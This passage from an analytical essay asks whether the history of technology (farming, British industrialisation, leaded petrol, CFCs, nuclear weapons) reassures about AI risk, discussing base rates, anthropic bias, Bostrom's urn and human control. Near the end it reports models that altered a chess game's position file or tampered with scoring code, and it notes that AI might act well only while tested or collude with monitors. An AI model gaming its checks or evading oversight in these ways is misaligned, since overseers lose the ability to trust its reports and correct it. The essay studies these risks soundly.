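Wages are only part of a standard of living, and the large towns that workers moved to had higher death rates. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in towns of more than 100,000 people was 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, about ten years below the national figure. They argued that conditions in fast-growing industrial towns had become much worse since the 1820s, as ratepayers refused to pay for infrastructure.

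Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, accepts that large towns were unhealthy but doubts that industry had made them worse. The life expectancy estimate for the 1830s relies on Glasgow alone, and the one for the 1840s on Liverpool and Manchester. Life expectancy in London had been even lower in the early and middle eighteenth century, at perhaps 18 to 22 years. Deaths among children aged one to four rose from about 1830 to 1870, but they also rose in the countryside, and Davenport attributes much of the increase to a more dangerous form of scarlet fever. After Szreter and Mooney objected to her methods, Davenport (2021), in *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*, applied theirs and still found no dramatic fall in urban life expectancy. Jedwab and Gindelsky (2022) also found that mortality fell in the cities of industrialising countries.

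Her case is persuasive, but British workers still had two generations of slow wage growth and about fifty years with no lasting gain in health. National life expectancy hardly changed between 1820 and the 1870s, because any improvement within town and country was cancelled out as more people moved to the towns, where life expectancy was lower. Workers were not clearly worse off than their grandparents, though the most pessimistic accounts claim they were.

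The episode is also a poor guide to what would happen if machines took over work quickly. Crafts warns that economists who want an example of rapid labour-saving progress that badly hurt workers' share of income "must look elsewhere". By the same reasoning, optimists can't use industrial Britain to show that workers come through rapid automation unharmed.

### Do large changes hurt first and help later?

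*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a forum post from May 2026, generalizes from these two cases. It accepts that farming and industry were good in the long run, but argues that they harmed most of the people immediately affected, so anyone who calls AI a normal technology should expect a bad period before a good one.

The post overstates some of its evidence. It describes "around ten thousand years of greatly worsened health and lifespans" after farming began, but the studies of skeletons find a smaller effect that varied by region, and they measure height rather than lifespan. It also says that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, but Crafts reports that textiles, metals and machine-making together provided 13.4% of jobs in 1851.

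The author asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history. Besides the two obvious cases, it listed writing, metalworking (especially iron) and a bundle of electricity, computing and telecommunications. The author then asked whether each was plausibly bad for most of the people it first affected, and ChatGPT made a case that all five were. Early writing, for instance, helped palaces and tax collectors long before ordinary people had anything to read. The author admits that the question was leading and that a neutral version had produced a list of benefits. The exercise shows only that someone can make a case against each technology, as they could against almost anything.

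Medicine and public health are an exception. Vaccines, sanitation and infection control helped people almost immediately and kept helping, and refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles probably belong in the same group. The proposed explanation is that these things directly provide something people want, while technologies that change how people produce and coordinate tend first to strengthen whoever already has power. AI could do both, since the same model might design a vaccine and run surveillance for a secret police force.

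One commenter thought the pattern was clearest for farming and fairly clear for writing, but not for electricity and the telephone, which were immediately useful to the people connected to them. The same commenter doubted that industry had created all the evils of industrial towns, saying that cities had been deadly since Roman times and that children had always worked because societies were too poor for them not to. Another disputed the exception for sanitation, arguing that in poor countries that acquired modern hygiene before modern farming, populations grew faster than the food supply and stayed poor. Others asked for evidence of this, but nobody provided any.

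The objection most relevant to AI concerned institutions. Oil has enriched rulers and ruined politics in many countries, but Norway already had a strong democracy when it found oil, and it did well. Modern societies might likewise handle a great technological change better than Britain did in 1800. The author replied that oil makes up a smaller share of Norway's economy than of the economies it has ruined, but agreed that institutions matter and that regulation had ended the worst industrial abuses.

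The author acknowledges that the history can establish little, because there are very few cases, they differ in many ways, and the right comparison for AI might be the arrival of a cleverer species rather than a technological revolution. The author still gives two-to-one odds that, if superintelligent AI exists in 2040 and the future looks at least moderately good, people will widely agree that AI was clearly harmful on balance for some period along the way. The post also suggests that this period could be much shorter than the last two, since farming's lasted ten thousand years and industry's about a hundred. But that trend is based on only two cases, and the studies of skeletons cast doubt on the first, farming.

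The post is more convincing when it warns against judging a technology by its early effects. At first, farming brought more food, and industry brought jobs and cheap goods. AI could do good in its first few years and still cause harm later, or start painfully and bring benefits later.

### Technologies that the favourable list leaves out

Lists of technology's successes usually include vaccines and electric light. Some of the technologies they omit did great harm, and others became safe only after governments intervened.

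The engineer Thomas Midgley had a part in two of them. In 1921, at General Motors, he discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Several workers who made the compound died of lead poisoning in 1924, but companies kept selling leaded petrol for decades. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that more than half of the Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children.

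Midgley also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928. They seemed clearly safer than the gases in earlier refrigerators, which could poison a household or catch fire. For more than forty years, anyone who judged CFCs by experience would have called them a success. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which has since ended nearly all CFC production. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

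Chemical weapons killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. A treaty of 1925 banned their use, another in force since 1997 banned their possession, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. Despite the bans, Syria's government used the nerve gas sarin against civilians in 2013. Nuclear weapons are under much looser control. They killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and the world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s before falling to around 12,000. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm.

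Commenters on *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argued over whether industry made war worse. One posted a table, produced with Claude, in which combat deaths rose from about 20,000 a year in the Thirty Years' War to well over two million a year in each world war. Another pointed out that the table omitted the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed 20 to 30 million people between 1850 and 1864. The table also doesn't adjust for population, and some hunter-gatherer societies lost a large share of their members to violence.

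The gains since 1800 remain despite these cases. Life expectancy rose even with deaths from lead, gas and bombs included. But it leaves out disasters that might have happened and harms that have yet to arrive, such as most of the damage from climate change. If there was a substantial chance of nuclear war in the twentieth century, that century's technology was riskier than its results suggest. The record also includes the effects of bans that governments imposed after seeing the damage, so it is weak evidence about how people would fare with a technology that did its worst damage before anybody could respond.

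### Who counts, and over what period

Whether a technology was good depends partly on when one asks. A British weaver in 1830 and a British factory worker in 1900 would have given different answers about the power loom, and both could have been right. Someone who cares equally about all generations will give later generations the most weight, because they contain far more people.

The choice between average and total welfare matters most for farming. A commenter on the May 2026 post suggested that there were probably more well-off people in AD 1000 than people in total in 10,000 BC. If adding good lives makes the world better, farming could have been a benefit even though the average person became worse off. The author replied that this is little comfort to people alive now who face a worse life. Another commenter argued that farming parents gained from having more surviving children, but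 withdrew the point after the author answered that rulers had taxed away much of the surplus.

Counting the effects on animals could reverse the verdict. Farmers slaughtered fewer than 7 billion chickens in 1961. By the early 2020s they slaughtered more than 70 billion a year, most of them raised on intensive farms that cheap feed, antibiotics and selective breeding had made possible. People disagree about how much chickens suffer and how much their suffering matters. Anyone who gives that suffering substantial weight will find it hard to say that the last sixty years went well overall, however much human life improved.

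In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that long-term progress has tended to make lives longer, freer and more prosperous, but asks whether speeding it up is good for humanity's whole future. The answer depends on whether faster progress also makes humanity end sooner. As a toy example, suppose humanity has five years left, and the value of life in each is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. Then progress jumps ahead by one year. If humanity still ends on the same date, the five years are worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. If it ends a year sooner, because some dangerous invention also arrives a year sooner, only the years worth 2, 3, 4 and 5 remain, and the total is 14, which is less than the 15 without the speed-up.

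Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, so Ord thinks the case for speeding up progress in general is weak. He sees a better case for advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others, such as safety measures ahead of the dangers they address. The May 2026 post objects that Ord leaves out the suffering during transitions and counts all future people equally with those alive today. People who reject that equal weighting may not accept his argument, but the objection doesn't show that the optimistic reading of history is right. Past gains in health and income can't settle Ord's question, because they would look the same so far whether or not progress was bringing humanity's end nearer.

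The table sets out how the main cases went for human beings.

| Transition | Early effect | Late effect | Length of the bad period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | More food and people, but shorter adults in many regions | Heights recovered in Europe | Up to 6,000 years in Central Europe; no clear drop in China |
| Industry in Britain | Wages lagged behind output; large towns were deadly | Real wages more than doubled from 1840 to 1900; lives lengthened from the 1870s | About 60 years for wages, 50 for life expectancy |
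| Vaccines and sanitation | Fewer deaths from infection | The gains continued | None clear |
| Leaded petrol | Better engines, but lead in children's blood | Bans ended its use in cars | About a century |
| CFCs | Safer refrigerators | Damage to the ozone layer, then slow recovery | From the 1970s or 1980s to about 2066 over Antarctica |
| Nuclear weapons | More than 100,000 deaths, then an arms race | No use in war since 1945, but a continuing risk | Not yet over |

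## How many independent observations does history contain?

People who doubt that AI will wreck civilization often point out that no technology has done so yet. The strength of this evidence depends on how many independent chances of disaster history contains, and people who agree on all the historical facts can still count 81, seven or one.

They also have to agree on what counts as a disaster. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. No technology has yet caused a disaster that large. As a share of population, the death toll would be more than twice that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Other researchers use lower thresholds. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) mentions a tenth of humanity and 10 million deaths,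 and industrial weapons helped push the death toll of each world war past the second of these.

### From a clean record to a probability

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace explains his method for predicting the next case after an unbroken run. Let *p* be the unknown chance that any one invention is catastrophic, and treat every value of *p* from zero to one as equally likely at the start. The chance that *n* inventions in a row are safe is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which averages 1/(*n* + 1) over all values of *p*. The same average for *n* + 1 inventions is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that the next invention is safe after *n* safe ones, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the chance that it is catastrophic is 1/(*n* + 2). This is the rule of succession, which also gave a chance of 1 in 102 for taw's hundred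 failed prophecies.

Many statisticians prefer a different starting point, the Jeffreys prior. It gives more weight to values of *p* near zero and near one, and its answer is the same whether one measures risk as a probability or as odds. In effect, it adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the record, where Laplace adds one of each. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5/(*n* + 1). *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) uses a third formula, 1/(3*n*), from the literature on estimating the risk of failures that have never happened.

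| What counts as one case | *n* | Rule of succession | Jeffreys prior | 1/(3*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each major invention | 81 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Each broad category, such as farming, writing or electricity | 7 | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| The whole industrial transition | 1 | 33% | 25% | 33% |

The choice of formula matters much less than the choice of *n*. With the Jeffreys prior, counting history as one case instead of 81 makes the estimated risk about forty times higher.

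With so short a record, the estimates in the bottom row depend more on the formulas than on the history of technology. With no cases, the first two formulas both give 50%, and hardly anyone thinks a new kind of invention starts with an even chance of destroying civilization. Suppose a forecaster instead starts at 1%, and holds that view as firmly as if it came from about fifty earlier cases. One safe transition lowers the estimate only to 0.98%, while 81 safe inventions lower it to 0.38%.

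Counting years instead of inventions raises the same difficulty. Baum notes that humanity has survived natural hazards for about 200,000 years, and his formula gives an extinction risk from them of around two in a million per year. For nuclear weapons, which had existed for 77 years when he wrote, it gives 0.4% per year. Neither hazard has caused extinction, so the estimates differ only because the records differ in length. The calculation would make any recent invention look dangerous, though nuclear weapons may well be more dangerous than volcanoes.

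### One connected history

All three formulas treat the cases as independent trials, but past technologies all belong to one connected history. This is the *single-history problem*. Early steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, the mines fuelled the engines, and railways carried the coal to factories. Telegraph lines followed the railways. Steam turbines now generate most of the world's electricity, which powers its computers. Inventors in different fields relied on the same patent laws, banks and universities, and sometimes they were the same person, as when Thomas Midgley worked on both leaded petrol and CFCs. If that history went well because of something its technologies shared, such as cheap coal or stable government, all 81 successes could result from the same good luck and amount to only one observation.

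Pollsters have a similar problem when they interview several people in one household. They estimate how many independent answers they really have, called the effective sample size, with the formula

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between any two cases, from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for identical ones. If *n* is 81 and *r* is 0.1, the formula gives 81/9, so only nine independent cases remain. The Jeffreys estimate of the risk then rises from 0.6% to 5%. A longer list of inventions would hardly help, because even a thousand of them with the same correlation are worth only 9.9 cases, and no list could be worth more than ten. If *r* is 0.5, the 81 inventions are worth about two.

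The formula is an approximation. It measures how precisely one can estimate an average, and is less suited to rare disasters. It also assumes that every pair of cases is equally correlated, although the telegraph has more in common with the telephone than with the plough. Nobody has measured *r* for the history of technology, so 0.1 is an assumption. Still, the formula shows that even a weak correlation between cases can remove most of the apparent evidence.

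Optimists who think that courts, markets and elections kept past technologies in check can accept that history is a single case and still reasonably expect the same for AI. If ten members of a family all vote the same way, their votes reveal little about the country but a lot about how an eleventh member will vote. On this view, the connections between past technologies likewise make the record more useful for predicting AI, but only if AI shares those connections, which the number of cases can't establish.

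History contains some separate trials. Before 1492, the Americas and Eurasia had been almost completely out of contact for more than ten thousand years, and people in both developed farming, cities and writing. Industrialization has no second trial, because it began in Britain and other countries copied it.

The record also includes a catastrophe, which happened when the two histories met. Bostrom suggests that the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest were catastrophic for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 55 million people died in the Americas in the century after 1492, around a tenth of the world's population. Most died of diseases that the ships carried, so it is debatable whether technology killed them. But anyone who counts societies instead of inventions has to include some that another society's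 technology destroyed.

### What survivors can see

Nobody can look back on human extinction, so survivors always see a record without it. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because some outcomes would have left nobody to observe them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this bias makes people underestimate the deadliest risks. The title refers to past disasters that no observer could have found.

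In the main example given by Ćirković and colleagues, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive one on 50 of the other 500. People on 50 of the 550 planets still inhabited, or about 9%, would find an eruption in their past. If survivors took that 9% as the risk of an eruption, they would be wrong, because the true risk is 5.5 times as high. The error grows as eruptions become deadlier. If an event would certainly kill everyone, survivors would find none in their past however common such events were, so Ćirković and colleagues wrote that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They were writing mainly about natural hazards, but the same reasoning would apply to a technology that could kill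 everyone.

Max Tegmark and Bostrom had made a similar argument in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). They argued that the survival of life on Earth for nearly 4 billion years doesn't show that catastrophes able to sterilize whole regions of space are very rare. Such catastrophes might strike a typical region every 10,000 years, with Earth an extremely lucky exception. To estimate how often they happen, Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of Earth's formation, about 9 billion years after the big bang. If these catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier.

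The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks these arguments overlook that surviving for a long time is itself evidence that the risk is low. Once a survivor takes that into account, he argues, the bias disappears and the observed frequency is a reliable guide.

Suppose there are 100,000 calm planets, where the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11, and 100,000 violent ones, where it is 1 in 2. As before, life survives one eruption in ten. After eleven periods, about 39,100 calm planets and 139 violent ones still have life, so a survivor who knows nothing else can give odds of 280 to 1 that their planet is calm. If the survivor then finds evidence of exactly one eruption in the rocks, that is more than most survivors on calm planets find, so it counts in favour of a violent planet, as Ćirković and colleagues would expect. But about 3,855 calm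 planets and only 54 violent ones have that history, so the odds are still 72 to 1 in favour of calm. The danger to the observer doesn't affect these odds. Someone who tossed a coin eleven times and got one head would reach the same odds between a coin that lands heads 1 time in 11 and a fair one.

Thomas also imagines two people with the same data about Earth's past. Jack lives on Earth, and Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Only Jill could have watched life on Earth end, so she can clearly treat its long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare or mild. Thomas sees no reason why Jack should reach a different conclusion from the same data.

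The other side usually compares humanity's survival to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, where catching only large fish reveals nothing about whether the pond has small ones. Thomas answers that the catch is uninformative because the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish in the pond. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish there, the large holes would be good evidence that the pond had no small ones. He argues that humanity's survival is like this second case, because a long-lived species is more likely where the risk is low. He acknowledges that his argument depends on a disputed question about what people can learn from finding out who they are, and philosophers who answer it differently could still find some bias.

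Thomas has the stronger argument when the risk is constant and the record is long. But if he is right, that only lets us take the record of technology at face value, which gives an estimate somewhere between 0.6% and 25% on the Jeffreys figures, and adds no new cases to it. Thomas himself says that forecasters have little evidence to use when a catastrophe would come from a new kind of technology.

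Most of this dispute doesn't apply to smaller disasters. If a technology had suddenly killed a tenth of humanity, survivors would have been there to record it. No such disaster is on record, apart from the doubtful case of the Americas, and that absence is informative whoever is right about the anthropic shadow. It is also evidence about the risk of extinction if large disasters are rarer versions of small ones. Asteroid impacts follow this pattern, so astronomers can use the number of small craters to estimate how often large impacts occur. But some technological risks have no small version. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere, which would have happened either everywhere or not at all.

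Survivors can also study near misses, which a count of disasters leaves out. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a list of such incidents, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between a third and a half. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the risk was always very low.

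### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many balls but no black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wisdom or care. They can't put a ball back, so if the urn contains a black one and they keep drawing, they will eventually reach it. He considers it an open question whether the urn contains one, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

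Bostrom's main example concerns nuclear weapons. Building one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have the bomb. Physicists did not know this when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too. No government could have removed all the glass and metal, so even a few people who wanted to destroy a city could have done it.

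Whether luck can explain the record depends on how many independent draws it contains. If one ball in ten were black, the chance of 81 safe draws would be about 0.02%, so luck would be a poor explanation. If the 81 inventions amounted to only nine independent draws, the chance would rise to 39%. And if only one ball in a hundred were black, the chance of 81 safe independent draws would be 44%. A long safe record is therefore good evidence that black balls are not common, but not that there are none.

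The larger difficulty is that the rule of succession assumes every invention has the same probability *p* of destroying civilization. Laplace warned that if someone changes the coin at every throw, "the past can shed no light upon the future". Most of the 81 inventions, such as the bicycle, could never have destroyed civilization, whoever used them, so their safety is no evidence about nuclear weapons. If only three inventions on the list were powerful enough to do it, only those three count, and the Jeffreys estimate of *p* for the next powerful invention is 12.5%.

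*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a model in which the danger changes at a certain date. From then on, small groups can use synthetic biology to kill on a vast scale, which adds a fixed risk of death for everyone each year that science did not pose before. Centuries of safe science before that date would be no evidence about the risk after it, and the longer the safe period, the more misleading a simple count would be. Baum similarly points out that hunter-gatherers survived volcanic eruptions for most of those 200,000 years but did not depend on electricity grids or global food trade.

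The change could also go the other way, since people have become better at handling some dangers. Governments took about fifty years to begin phasing out leaded petrol, but agreed to limit CFCs thirteen years after the first warning.

Bostrom acknowledges that the urn is too simple and suggests several changes. Strings could tie some balls together, so that drawing one pulls out others. The urn could be a long tube, because certain inventions have to come before others. The balls could also have textures that hint at their colour before anyone draws them. This last change matters most for AI, because if people can learn something about a technology's dangers before they build it, they don't have to treat it as a random draw. An estimate based only on the colours of earlier balls leaves out what they have learned.

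### What a single case can show

People who defend the historical record can also argue that we need far fewer cases to predict a thing if we know why it happens. When Laplace applied his rule of succession to the sunrise, he took history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. He immediately added that the odds were far better for anyone who understood what makes it rise.

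Before the atomic test of 1945, for example, there had been no nuclear explosions to count, and with *n* at zero the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster. Physicists instead worked out how quickly the burning air would lose energy, and concluded that the reaction would die out. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* finds such arguments convincing because they rest on well-established physics, though they gave no probability. The method can also fail. The 1954 Castle Bravo test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because its American designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would play almost no part.

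Scientists who study the origin of life reason from a single case. Life appeared fairly early in Earth's history, which suggests that it starts easily under the right conditions. David Spiegel and Edwin Turner showed in 2012 that this evidence is weak, because the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. In 2020 David Kipping used a more neutral prior and more of Earth's timeline, and found odds of at least 3 to 1 that life starts quickly. The single case provides some evidence but doesn't settle the question, and chemists can add more by testing which molecules form under early-Earth conditions.

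The industrial transition happened once, but it included thousands of occasions on which a machine entered a trade, a town grew or a parliament passed a safety law. These events are connected, but they differ enough for historians to test explanations against them. If people gained because factory owners needed workers, for example, wages should have risen faster where workers were scarce. An explanation that passes such tests is more useful than a longer list of inventions, and it also helps identify where the historical record stops applying.

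## Why did past technology turn out well, and would those causes persist?

Past technology may have done people good because people invented it, decided how to use it and did most of the work. Or technology may tend to do good whoever is in charge, because cheaper goods and better medicines help people. The historical record alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters because the first is a reason to worry about advanced AI and the second is a reason to relax.

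Suppose again that 90% of technologies turn out well when people direct them. The two explanations then lead to different predictions only for a situation that has never occurred. The 30% in this table is invented.

| Chance that a technology turns out well | If human direction matters | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| People invent, decide and work | 90% | 90% |
| Machines do most of this | 30% | 90% |

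Statisticians compare explanations with a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. If a record contains 80 technologies, all directed by people, and 72 turned out well, the record is equally probable under both explanations, so the ratio is exactly 1. Bayes's rule multiplies the starting odds by this ratio, so someone who began at even odds stays there. That person puts the chance of a good result without human direction at 60%, halfway between the 30% and 90% expected under the two explanations. A record of 800 technologies would leave the 60% unchanged if people had directed all of them too.

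Many other things have also stayed constant throughout the history of technology. Earth has always had one moon, for example, but nobody thinks that affected how technology turned out. A constant factor deserves attention only if there is some reason to think it affected the results, so the dispute is about causes. Human direction has also varied a little, since rulers and employers have needed people more in some places than in others.

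Four proposed causes are relevant to AI. People could see failures and correct them, machines had no aims of their own, technology changed slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and rulers and firms needed people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers.

### Seeing failures and correcting them

In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners to carry paying passengers, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other. Investigators put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal split at the corner of a window. The manufacturer redesigned the aircraft, and its rivals learned from the mistake. Many technologies became safe in roughly this way, which requires a failure that people can see, survivors with time to investigate it, and an authority with the power to halt the technology's use. Leaded petrol, by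 contrast, poisoned children for half a century, partly because nobody could see the damage without a blood test and partly because the companies that sold it did not want to look.

Advanced AI could weaken all of these conditions. A system that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards. Millions of copies of one model share the same flaws and might all fail at the same time. And if AI also investigates the failures, people will know only what another AI reports about them.

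In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case that correction will still work. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people put AI to use, long after a laboratory builds it, so individuals, firms and governments have many chances to step in. They don't claim to know what the harms will be. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor say hadn't materialised when they wrote in 2025, while the spread of AI companions surprised most observers. They want institutions that can respond quickly to harms nobody predicted. They also think many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

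This argument is persuasive for a hospital that buys a program to read X-rays, because the hospital can stop using it. But it assumes that people will keep making the decisions about deployment, which advanced AI might also take over. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that parts of their framework may eventually need revising. They write "We do not know" about what follows the period they describe, and they compare their position to the start of the industrial revolution, when it was useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict computers.

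### Machines without aims

Past machines could cause harm by accident, as when a boiler exploded, and their owners often put them to bad uses. But the machines had no goals or plans of their own, so a government that could control the owners could also control the machines.

People have built organisations with something like aims. London merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade in spices, and two centuries later it ruled much of India with an army of around 260,000 men. Hardly anyone had intended this. The British government took over the company's powers in 1858, and could do so partly because the company was made up of people, who could refuse its orders and mostly obeyed British law. A company staffed by AI agents would not have this safeguard.

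Some AI systems have already used methods that nobody asked for. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told models to beat a strong chess program, and some models altered the file that recorded the positions of the pieces. METR found the same year that OpenAI's o3 sometimes tampered with the code that scored its work.

Neither result shows that a model has an aim that lasts from one task to the next. But a firm that ran a model a million times a day would have to deal with 10,000 cases of cheating a day even if the model cheated only 1% of the time.

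Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right aims, and that this doesn't look especially hard. Banks do something similar with employees, using safeguards that don't depend on a clerk's honesty. They limit what each clerk can access, require a second signature on large payments and send in auditors. But the auditors have to understand the accounts. If only another AI can follow what an advanced AI is doing, people have to know that the second AI is reliable and that the two won't collude.

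### Time to adapt

Industrial technology spread slowly enough for schools, unions and safety laws to develop alongside it, though they came too late for the first generations of workers. Parliament appointed the first professional factory inspectors in 1833, nearly seventy years after Watt devised his condenser, and most working men in Britain got the vote between 1867 and 1918. Slow change also let families adjust. A handloom weaver could stay at his loom on falling pay while his son learned another trade.

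Nuclear weapons came much faster. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission in Berlin and the bombing of Hiroshima, but the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not open for signature until 1968, after the Cuban missile crisis. Penicillin also spread quickly, though, and its effects were almost all good. Speed seems to be most dangerous when a technology needs new rules before people can use it safely.

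Much of the delay in the past came from the time people took to learn new methods, redesign workplaces and persuade their colleagues. Advanced AI could do much of this work itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if its abilities grow quickly, because organisations and laws change slowly. One of their examples is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

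Air traffic control is a good example, but it has no competitors. An insurer that refuses to reorganise around AI could lose its customers to a new firm with no old habits to change. Another of their examples shows that a barrier can fall quickly. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried them. Use rose sharply after the company released GPT-5, which switched to such a model automatically.

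### When rulers and firms need people

During the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, British army doctors rejected so many volunteers as unfit that the government held an inquiry into the nation's health. Parliament provided for school meals in 1906 and for medical inspections in schools in 1907. In 1918, the last year of the First World War, it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many servicemen from the age of 19. These reforms had other motives too, but a state that needs healthy soldiers has a reason to feed poor children even if its ministers don't care about them.

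Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine generalise the point in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays on the economics of AI. They say powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state that taxes many kinds of work gains when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. Technology firms have offered programmers free meals and laundry for much the same reason. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, most of these investments stop paying off. Parents might still want human teachers, but a government would no longer have a financial reason to fund the schools.

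History gives this theory only partial support, because people whose labour was needed have often been treated very badly. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that the gains from technology do not spread automatically. Better ploughs and mills raised output in medieval Europe, but lords and the Church took most of the surplus. The cotton gin, invented in 1793 to separate cotton fibre from seed, greatly increased American planters' need for labour, which they met through slavery. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

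The Black Death also shows that workers gained from being scarce only where they could leave, refuse or organise. The plague killed a third or more of England's people from 1348, and the survivors' wages rose over the following century despite laws meant to hold them down. In much of eastern Europe, lords who were short of labour eventually tied peasants to the land instead.

Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that ordinary people benefit when new technology creates tasks for them, as railways did for drivers, clerks and engineers, and when they have enough power to claim a share of the gains. But Crafts's estimate that labour's share of income rose slightly in industrialising Britain is hard to reconcile with the idea that factory owners kept the early gains. Other economists doubt that anyone can predict which inventions will create tasks and which will only replace workers. If Acemoglu and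 Johnson are right, advanced AI threatens both conditions, since it could take over the new tasks as well as the old ones, and workers who are no longer needed would have no leverage in a strike.

### Is democracy a passing condition?

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, applies the same reasoning to government in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). For about five thousand years, nearly all states were dictatorships, and democracy became common only in the last two hundred years. Trends of that length often reverse, as democracy did in ancient Greece.

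Garfinkel explains the recent rise of democracy with a theory by Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. On this theory, elites resist democracy because voters might take their wealth, and they give way when they fear voters less or fear revolt more. Industrialization reduced the first fear and increased the second. A car factory is harder to redistribute than a landed estate because it can't be usefully divided, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also benefit from educated workers, so they object less to tax-funded schools. Meanwhile, city crowds, strikes and mass armies gave ordinary people more ways to put pressure on elites.

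Automation would undo much of this. Strikes and refusals to serve would lose their force, machines might put down protests, and a population living on welfare payments would have more reason to demand redistribution. Garfinkel guessed there is about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years, if people and states still exist then. A reader replied that the guess should stay closer to 50% until someone counts how many two-century trends have lasted. Nobody has made that count, so the long history of dictatorship is a weaker base rate than it looks.

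Democracy is also older than industry, which counts against the idea that factories produced it. The political scientist David Stasavage says in *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (Democracy Paradox, 2021) that early forms of democracy emerged independently in many societies, including the Huron in North America. But his explanation in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* partly resembles Garfinkel's. Rulers with strong bureaucracies, or with dense populations that were easy to reach, could tax people without their consent, but those who lacked officials and didn't know what people produced had to rely on local councils and notables, and so had to seek consent. AI could give any government the knowledge that those early rulers lacked.

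### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from governments to whole societies. It argues that people could lose control even if no AI tried to seize power, because AI became a better choice than a person for almost every role. Each step in that direction might look sensible to whoever took it. Firms would replace workers and then managers. AI would produce most films, songs and friendly conversation, and culture would drift towards whatever spreads best. Governments that no longer needed citizens' taxes or labour would have less reason to listen to them. These changes would reinforce each other, since people who earn less have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to protect their incomes.

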